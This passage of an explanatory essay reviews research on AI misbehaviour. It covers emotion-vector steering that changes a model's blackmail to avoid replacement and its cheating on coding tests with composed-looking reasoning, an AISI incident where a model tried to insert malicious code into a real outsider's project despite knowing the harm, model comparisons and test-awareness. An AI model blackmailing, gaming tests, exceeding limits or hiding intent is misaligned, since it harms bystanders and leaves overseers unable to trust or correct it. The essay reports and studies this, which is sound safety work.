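| Much more "angry" | The model told the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage |

With less of "nervous", the model seemed to lose its hesitation, while desperation had the opposite effect. The result for "nervous" fits the idea that unpleasant feelings hold people back, as does the finding that patients with damage to the emotional parts of the brain more readily approve of smothering the baby. An AI without any functional emotions would lack the nervousness that restrained this model, but also the desperation and anger that drove it to blackmail, so it wouldn't obviously behave worse in this test.

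An AI can be calm without being kind. The early model used blackmail when it was minutes from being replaced. A superintelligence that had already taken over would have little to be desperate about, but it could still calmly starve people if it had another use for their land. The experiment is therefore more relevant to killing in self-defence than to extinction as a side effect.

The same vectors affected cheating. The researchers gave the model programming problems it couldn't solve honestly, but whose tests it could pass with a trick. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered the trick. The model cheated more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm". In some cases of desperate cheating, its written reasoning looked composed and methodical, so someone who read only the reasoning would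 have noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors directly as an early warning. It advises against training models to suppress emotional language, since this might only teach them to hide what is going on inside.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions the comparison with human emotions. Anthropic found one consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies widely. In animals, an emotion also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation all at once, while the vectors mostly alter what the model writes. Anthropic also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors follow whatever emotion matters to the current passage, including a fictional character's. These are good reasons not to call the model frightened or desperate in the human sense, but changing the vectors still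 changes how often it resorts to blackmail.

An attempt to repeat the work on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave weaker results. *Gemotions* followed the same general method, using 171,000 stories written by another AI. Gemma chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with more "calm", 89% with more "desperate" and 91% with less "calm". All three changes are in the expected direction, but each condition had only 100 runs, and even the gap between 82% and 91% falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The starting rate of 86% also left little room for an increase.

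### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, a more recent Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. It tried to slip malicious code into a real software project belonging to someone unconnected to the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

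During the incident, the model described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the replay just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary. These suggested or stated that the project's owner was a real human outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

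With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is alarming given a direct order, but it had attacked in every run before the change. Being told not to attack affected Mythos 5's behavior much more than being told that its victim was real. A person with psychopathic traits might likewise obey a rule without caring about the victim.

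Mythos 5 may have been less indifferent than this comparison suggests, because it often seemed to need an excuse to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the project's owner was real and counted 15 kinds of clearly bad argument in its answers. For example, it inferred that the owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing tasks. However, in many runs, Mythos 5 and the other models that attacked did so without mentioning possible harm.

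Other models also behaved the way Mythos 5 did. In a second experiment, the researchers placed eight models in 100 different simulated exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
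| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, while OpenAI's models got worse with each release. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both made no attacks, but the GPT-5.5 result is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it ran into practical difficulties, and a more capable model would overcome more of them.

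The improvement in Anthropic's models may not be real either. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models had become more considerate or only better at recognising tests.

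In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Even so, its instructions didn't permit the attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported, from pre-release tests, that the model carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

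### From these models to a superintelligence

Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour. The Mythos 5 replay shows that a model can recognise a harm when asked and inflict it anyway, and this remains true however many other models behave well. Good behaviour might reflect restraint, weak abilities, or a suspicion of being tested. In separate tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It warned that this didn't prove they never would, because the models might have known they were being tested and the researchers had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

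Tests can miss rare bad behaviour. If a model behaves well in all of 300 runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be tolerable in a program that only cheats on routine tasks, but an AI capable of a takeover would need to attempt one only once.

The percentages also don't measure a fixed drive. One sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attacks from five to one, and another about duty could make agents vote for their own removal. If a model's behaviour depends this much on how its prompt is worded, a test shows only how it acts in the situation tested, and a superintelligence would face situations that no tester has written. A more consistent AI might be safer or more dangerous than these models, depending on what it was consistent about.

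Researchers also can't offer a model a real chance to take over the world. The agents in the fishery gained a few units of fish, and Mythos 5 was trying to get a piece of data in an exercise. Today's models need people to run their computers, so they have never been able to ignore everyone else without consequences. Researchers can describe such a situation in a prompt, but a model clever enough to take over would probably be clever enough to doubt it.

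How much these results apply to a superintelligence depends on how developers build it. If they develop it from today's language models, those models' behavior is early evidence of how it would act, including their reluctance to exile a named companion and their readiness to explain away harm to a victim. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, and if he is right, both the good and the bad results are weak evidence. The experiments would still have shown that understanding a harm doesn't reliably stop a model from causing it, even when the model learned most of what it knows from people.
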